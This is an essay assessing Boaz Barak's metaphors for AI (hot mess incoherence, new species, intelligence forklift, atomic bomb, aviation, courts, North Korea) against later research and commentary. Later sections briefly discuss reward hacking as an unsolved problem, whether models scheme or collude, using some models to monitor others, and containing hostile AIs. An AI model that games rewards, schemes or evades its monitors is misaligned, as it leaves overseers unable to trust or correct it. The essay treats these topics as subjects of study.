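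The most important caveat in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* is that an entity can become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. The post suggests that effective capability is roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction applied coherently, so if the total grows tenfold while the fraction halves, the entity becomes five times as effective. A reply to the forum version questioned whether an agent has to be more coherent than another to harm it. Humans were rated less coherent than simpler animals in the survey, yet they are much more dangerous to those animals than the animals are to them.

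Three years later, he and his colleagues used measurements instead of opinions in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). They asked each model the same question at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts, using the formula error = bias² + variance. A model's error is bias if it picks the same wrong answer every time, and mostly variance if its answers scatter. They defined incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1.

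Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar.

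Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but slightly less coherent on the hardest, though the researchers call the second trend noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained tiny models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, they learned where to go faster than they learned to get there reliably.

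*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that this "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model that almost never errs can still score close to 1 if its few errors are random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. In the programming tasks, if a model's code passes an automatic test in a share *p* of its attempts, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which add up to an error of 1 − *p*. The incoherence on that test is therefore *p*, so a model that passes nine times out of ten scores 0.9 and one that always fails scores zero.

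A reply from the paper's team accepted that the word had confused people and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. The paper now calls the quantity "error-incoherence". The results are still useful for understanding how models fail on long tasks, but they are weak evidence about whether a much more capable system would pursue a goal of its own.

Even if its findings hold, the paper supports Barak less than it seems to, because all its main tasks had a right answer that the researchers could specify. Hägele and colleagues write that where the training objective is poorly specified, they worry that this flaw would come to dominate the errors of very capable models as other sources of error shrank. So if the paperclip maximizer is less likely, the genie matters more, and Barak thought developers already had well-understood remedies for the genie.

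### A new species

Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and the fate of chimpanzees depends largely on what humans do. If an AI had a "brain" at least three times as large as ours, measured by its number of parameters, one might expect our fate to depend largely on what it does. Barak calls this an important view to consider, but he thinks it treats AI too much like a person, partly because intelligence doesn't have to come with agency.

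Barak's main objection is to generalizing from some AIs to all of them. He has no doubt that some AI will eventually resemble an individual creature, such as a robot with its own goals that can prove hard theorems and cook an omelette in a messy kitchen. But he doubts that every strong AI, or even most, will be like that.

That is a fair criticism of the species metaphor as a general description of AI. It is a weaker answer to the danger, which doesn't require every AI to be like a creature. One such AI might be enough if it were sufficiently powerful, though the others could help people contain it. A commenter agreed with Barak that developers could build intelligence without agency, but expected them to build agents because the incentives to do so are strong.

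Barak also objects that intelligence "is not a single number". Chess ratings predict fairly well who will beat whom, but mathematicians have no similar rating, because each of two leading mathematicians can prove theorems that the other can't. A larger brain therefore wouldn't mean that AI surpassed humans at everything. The reply on LessWrong was that many people who use the species argument don't think of intelligence as a single number either, and that one can make the argument without mentioning brain size. AI would only have to be better at the skills that determine who controls what happens, such as planning, persuasion and inventing technology.

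For AI models, a single number summarizes ability better than Barak suggests. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that one underlying factor explained nearly 80 percent of the variation between language models on a set of standard tests, which means that a model that is good at one test is usually good at the others. But this finding compares models with each other, and they could all share the same strengths and weaknesses relative to people.

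### How long will AI's skills stay uneven?

Barak expected "an extended period" in which AI would be better than humans at some things and worse at others, and he gave a rule for estimating its length. If an AI needs 10^X times as much compute to reach average human performance at the hardest skill as at the easiest, the period lasts roughly 7X years. This assumes that progress comes mainly from larger models and from Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6, years. If the hardest skill needed a thousand times as much compute as the easiest, the period would last about 20 years.

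Training compute has grown much faster than Moore's law because companies buy more chips as well as better ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes 1.4 to 1.7 years, and a gap that would take 20 years to close under Moore's law closes in four to five.

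Even that may be too slow. Barak cites an estimate that going from beating chance on a benchmark to saturating it takes three to four orders of magnitude more compute. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. At Epoch's growth rate, training compute would have grown only five to seven times in those 14 months, less than one order of magnitude. Most of the improvement must have come from something other than larger training runs, such as better training methods or more compute spent on each answer, and Barak's rule leaves those out.

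His prediction that skills would be uneven has held up better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and no model met Epoch's standard for its staff on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A program can check the answer to a FrontierMath problem but can't easily check whether a researcher has noticed what matters, so more compute alone may not close this gap.

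## Does Barak's rule hold up in his own writing and in other people's?

Barak's rule allows writers to compare one aspect of AI, or one type of system used in one way, to something familiar. He says in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* that he is "by no means anti metaphor", and his other posts are full of comparisons, so they are a good place to test how useful the rule is.

### From chess to the atomic bomb

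In November 2022, Barak and Edelman imagined a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against one run entirely by AI. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, they doubted that the all-AI company would have a significant advantage. In April 2023, Aaronson and Barak sorted possible futures into five in *Five Worlds of AI*, from AI Fizzle to "Paperclipalypse". A post comparing language models to forklifts followed in May, and the metaphors essay in June. In July, *The shape of AGI* argued that AI would be hard to rank against people for a long time, since GPT-4 could beat the median student on 20 advanced school exams and still lose at tic-tac-toe without detecting the loss.

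The August post, *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, follows the rule almost exactly. Barak gives two ways AI differs from the bomb and one way it is similar. The first difference is that a bomb can only destroy, whereas AI can help both a hacker and a company patching its software. The second is that physicists could estimate a bomb's size with pen and paper before anyone had built one, but nobody can estimate a future AI's abilities that way.

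The similarity is that costs fall. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, almost 1 percent of American GDP at the time, mainly because it was rushed. Other countries later built bombs, or came close, for much less. Barak thinks new technologies generally go from impossible to inevitable in this way, and he expects AI to do so too. He concludes that, in the long run, pauses in AI development probably won't make a difference and regulation can do little about AI's capabilities.

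That is a lot to conclude from one shared aspect, especially in a post that stresses how badly people predict AI. One of Barak's own facts also counts against the conclusion. Seventy-five years after Hiroshima, only nine countries had nuclear weapons, although many more could have afforded them by then. Barak followed his rule by saying which aspect he was comparing, but he still concluded too much from it.

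### The intelligence forklift

Barak's most developed metaphor is in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*. The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak is much weaker, but he and a forklift he was driving would together be stronger than she is. So if strength means what one can get done with it, it belongs to the driver and machine together. People can also combine the strength of several machines, or divide it between tasks.

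Barak suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way. As humans became more intelligent, they also became more able to choose their own goals, so it is hard to imagine great intelligence without agency. But a pretrained language model only continues text, and many problems can be written as text to continue. His example is to give a future model a year's physics papers and ask it to predict the next one. A model that did this well would be extremely intelligent without being an agent.

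The forklift needs a driver, and Barak accepts that the driver could be another AI. He expects many drivers, because if agents get most of their intelligence from a machine that other agents can also use, a world of many competing agents becomes more likely than one with a single dominant agent. He adds that such a world "might not be safer, but it is different."

In the comments, Barak wrote that in a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4, the next-token predictor would account for 99.9% of the compute, and the training and prompting that turned it into a trader would account for the rest. He thought it had to be this way because a model that acts and then waits for a reward can't get through trillions of training steps.

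The 0.1% figure is out of date, because reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training. The reward also comes quickly when the system writes a program and an automatic test checks it. But the share of compute was always a poor measure of agency. A forklift driver makes all the decisions while supplying almost none of the strength. Similarly, even 0.1% of the compute could be enough to give a system goals.

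One commenter argued that predictors are easy to turn into agents, and that competition would push companies to do it. The commenter also expected prediction itself to produce agency eventually, particularly if the training text included records of what earlier models had done. Barak agreed that people would build agents. He saw this as specialization, with agents doing some jobs and the predictor doing most of the hard work for all of them. The commenter replied that in that case Barak was "preaching to the choir", and that his claim was probably less interesting or less true than he thought, depending on what he wanted to conclude from it.

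The commenter has the stronger argument. The forklift metaphor is a good answer to anyone who assumes that intelligence automatically brings goals with it, but we can't use it to predict what companies will build, and they have since built a great many agents. It also leaves out the fact that a language model will act as an agent if prompted to, as Barak says in the same post, whereas nobody can get a forklift to drive itself by asking. The metaphor passes his test, since he names the type of system and the property he means, but it still misses something important for safety.

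### Aircraft, courts and North Korea

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* appeared in January 2025, a year after Barak joined OpenAI. He left out hedges to make it easier to read, and he supported several of its claims with comparisons.

Aviation supports the claim that AI safety won't happen on its own. Only about one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident. Airlines and their passengers have always had strong reasons to want safe flights, but it took 50 years for deaths per kilometre travelled to fall about a hundredfold. Barak then explains that AI is harder to make safe because it is developing much faster and has no single outcome to track like whether a plane landed safely.

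This comparison works well because most of the differences strengthen the argument. If safety came slowly even in aviation, it is unlikely to come quickly and by itself in a field with less time and more ways to fail. One difference weakens the argument, because developers can run thousands of tests on a model without anyone dying.

The comparison with courts is about how AI *should* behave, which the rule doesn't cover. Where an AI's written specification is clear, Barak wants the AI to follow it exactly. Where it is unclear, the AI should follow its spirit, as a jury of ordinary people would understand it. He doesn't want AI to be as literal as the genies in fables. He accepts the drawback that such an AI could never do what Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when the Soviet officer judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report it to his superiors as an attack.

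Replies to *six thoughts on ai safety* on LessWrong questioned how far the legal comparison goes. One commenter asked what happens if every reasonable reading of the specification requires something bad, as sometimes happens in law. Barak hoped that AIs would, like good judges, interpret the text more creatively as the result of following it becomes more extreme. But he ruled out "jury nullification", in which a jury acquits someone it believes broke the law. He borrows the common sense of juries but not their power to defy the law, which is the kind of selective comparison his rule recommends.

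Another commenter's objection is harder to answer. Barak had pointed out that American laws and regulations run to hundreds of thousands of pages, and argued that complex systems need detailed rules. The commenter cited an experiment in which a model trained on the single principle of doing what is best for humanity turned out about as harmless as models trained on many specific principles. Human institutions may need long codes for reasons that don't apply to language models. Barak had given a similar warning in the metaphors essay, using curriculum learning as an example of why intuitions about human learners may not carry over to models.

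Barak uses North Korea to support the hardest claim in the post, that humanity can survive a superintelligence that doesn't share its aims. North Korea has an estimated 50 or more bombs at least as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and with its present weapons it might have ruled the world two hundred years ago. Today it is a pariah state, 178th in the world in GDP per capita. Barak concludes that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its *relative* power, so people can contain a dangerous AI if the AIs on their side have far more compute.

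This is a reasonable comparison of one aspect. But Barak's claim about survival also requires three things for which North Korea is no evidence: that there will be many superintelligences, that most of them will be on our side, and that defence won't take vastly more resources than attack.

Commenters challenged these assumptions. One pointed out that AIs are much more alike than people are, because a powerful AI can copy itself, and that if developers fail to align one AI, they will probably fail with the others for the same reason. Another argued that each dangerous technology is a separate threat, and that people would have to survive all of them within a few years. A defence can also be possible in principle but out of reach, as it would have been if an asteroid had been heading for Earth in 1825.

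The most specific exchange was about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that are built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules and might escape immune defences. A commenter thought 50 experts could build them and kill most of humanity. Barak replied that if 5,000 experts were preparing defences against those 50, "we have a good shot." The commenter thought the attackers' advantage could be well over 100 to 1, in which case 5,000 would not be enough. Barak said he was not a biologist and found it very hard to argue about such scenarios.

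He also narrowed his claim to say that people should be able to keep hostile AIs at bay if the AIs were "completely dominated", in the way that the United States dominates North Korea but not Russia. He did not claim that survival was guaranteed. The narrower claim is much easier to defend, but it assumes a favourable balance of power. Even then, the example is only partly comforting, because nobody has managed to take away North Korea's nuclear weapons.

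### What changed by 2026

In January 2025 Barak cited the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that governments can act fast and impose harsh measures when they must. By March 2026 he was more pessimistic. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he wrote that society was not ready for AI and showed no signs of getting ready, and that "it is hard to overestimate government's capability for inaction." In July, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he compared the quick response to COVID with the slow response to climate change, and warned that AI might turn out to be more like the climate. This is a better use of history than citing COVID alone, which had suggested that governments would cope, because the two conflicting precedents show that we don't know whether they will.

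He also became more open to a pause. In March he thought it neither feasible nor practical. In July he still saw many problems with it, including that it might entrench the leading companies as the Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the existing nuclear powers, but he wrote that a verifiable pause "should certainly be one of the policy options we consider."

Barak reported in March that more capable models were also better aligned, though not by enough to match the rising stakes. He listed reward hacking among the unsolved problems. He was most encouraged by seeing little sign that models scheme or collude, because this lets developers use some models to monitor others.

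In the July post, Barak calls this situation "bounded misalignment". He argues that when a current model fails at a task, the failure is related to the task and isn't part of a secret plan of the model's own. The model may follow the letter of its instructions but miss their spirit, or it may ignore common sense in pushing to finish. Barak admits that he hasn't defined the term precisely or justified the claim that most misalignment is of this kind, and he can't rule out that more capable models will scheme.

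This is close to the genie metaphor, although Barak doesn't mention genies there. In 2023 he wrote that the genie's problem had well-understood solutions. By 2026 he was describing real models in much the same terms. He treated this as fairly good news, because a model that misreads one request can still help catch another model that has misread a different request.

Barak's use of the phrase "hot mess" changed. In the 2023 essay it referred to Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis about incoherent intelligence, which gave Barak a reason to doubt the paperclip maximizer. In July 2026 he used it for a society overwhelmed by many problems at once, such as job losses, a terrorist attack carried out with AI, and a secret arms race between America and China. He thinks this is the most likely way for AI to turn out badly. He compares it to the First World War, which had many causes and became longer and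 wider than anyone had intended. He compares only this one aspect, and doesn't claim that the war makes the outcome more likely.

Barak still calls AI systems "entities of a very different type than humanity ever encountered". He also still denies that one clever idea will solve alignment and worries about any single party having too much control.

That last worry is the subject of *All Watched Over* (2026), also from July. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had suggested that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources to people, while stressing how uncertain this was. Barak thought this made AI a parent who rewards and punishes its human children, which to him looked "rather close to a benevolent dictator". He preferred the example of the 1970s hobbyists who took control of computing away from companies like IBM by building small, cheap machines.

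Barak acknowledges that the comparison with IBM fails in one respect, since AI systems are getting bigger and more expensive, whereas the hobbyists succeeded because computers were getting smaller. This difference removes most of the support that history could give to his hope for decentralised AI. His remaining argument, which is serious and doesn't depend on the comparison, is that voters and legislators can choose to spread power widely, as the American system of checks and balances does.

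### Other people's rules for analogies

Matthew Barnett, in *Against Most, but Not All, AI Risk Analogies* (January 2024), is more critical of analogies than Barak is. He accepts that they can help explain an idea to a newcomer, but he thinks people regularly mistake them for arguments. For example, comparing AI to invading aliens gives the impression that someone has a credible model of how AI will behave. He prefers to describe AIs as things that people bring into their own society and deliberately shape. A commenter objected that this description evokes children, which is also an analogy, and a much more comforting one than aliens.

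The commenter is right that any description of something new will remind readers of something old. Barnett's complaint still suggests a useful test, which is to remove the analogy and see what argument is left. Barak can still argue that safety work takes time and that AI is moving fast without comparing AI to aviation. But if he drops the North Korea analogy, he needs evidence about how many AIs will be aligned and how much defence will cost, which his commenters were asking for.

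Matthijs Maas's 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI lists 55 analogies for AI, including Barak's forklift. Maas is interested in how they affect policy, and holds that a metaphor is more or less suitable for a purpose, never simply right or wrong. This matters in law because a legislator who thinks of AI as a forklift will want to know who was operating it, rather than how to contain it, as they would with a new species.

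But people draw conclusions from metaphors, and those conclusions *can* be wrong. Someone who thinks of a language model as a blurry copy of the web should expect it never to prove a new theorem, yet language models have done so this year. Barak's essay is at its best when it tests such conclusions, and judging them only as "more or less suitable" would be too lenient.

### Do metaphors change what people think?

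Barak worries that metaphors mislead the general public, but he offers no evidence that they do. In *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of Americans for their own metaphors for AI, collecting over 12,000 responses in a year. They sorted the answers into 20 common types and used language models to rate how human, warm and competent each answer made AI seem. Over the year, ratings of human-likeness rose 34 percent and ratings of warmth rose 41 percent. Together, the metaphors and ratings accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI.

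This shows that people who trust AI describe it differently from people who don't, but not that the descriptions cause the trust. Good experiences with a chatbot may lead someone both to trust it and to call it a friend.

To test whether a metaphor changes people's opinions, researchers have to choose the metaphor themselves. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky did this for crime in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). Participants read a short report about rising crime in a fictional city, which described crime either as a beast preying on the city or as a virus infecting it. The beast group more often proposed tougher policing and punishment, while the virus group more often proposed looking for root causes and reforming society. When asked what had influenced them, most participants cited the crime statistics, which were the same in both versions.

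Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated Thibodeau and Boroditsky's study in four experiments in 2014, adding a version with no metaphor, and found that the metaphors had no effect. Reading about crime made people favour tougher enforcement whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that people's ideas about which policies fit which metaphor had shifted since the original study, and that the effect returned once the policies were reclassified. An effect that depends this much on how researchers sort the answers is probably small, at least for a single word in a short report. A magazine article that develops one comparison over several pages may have a larger effect. If the effect is real, though, Barak's advice to remember a metaphor's limitations may not protect readers much, because most people in the original study didn't realise the metaphor had influenced them.
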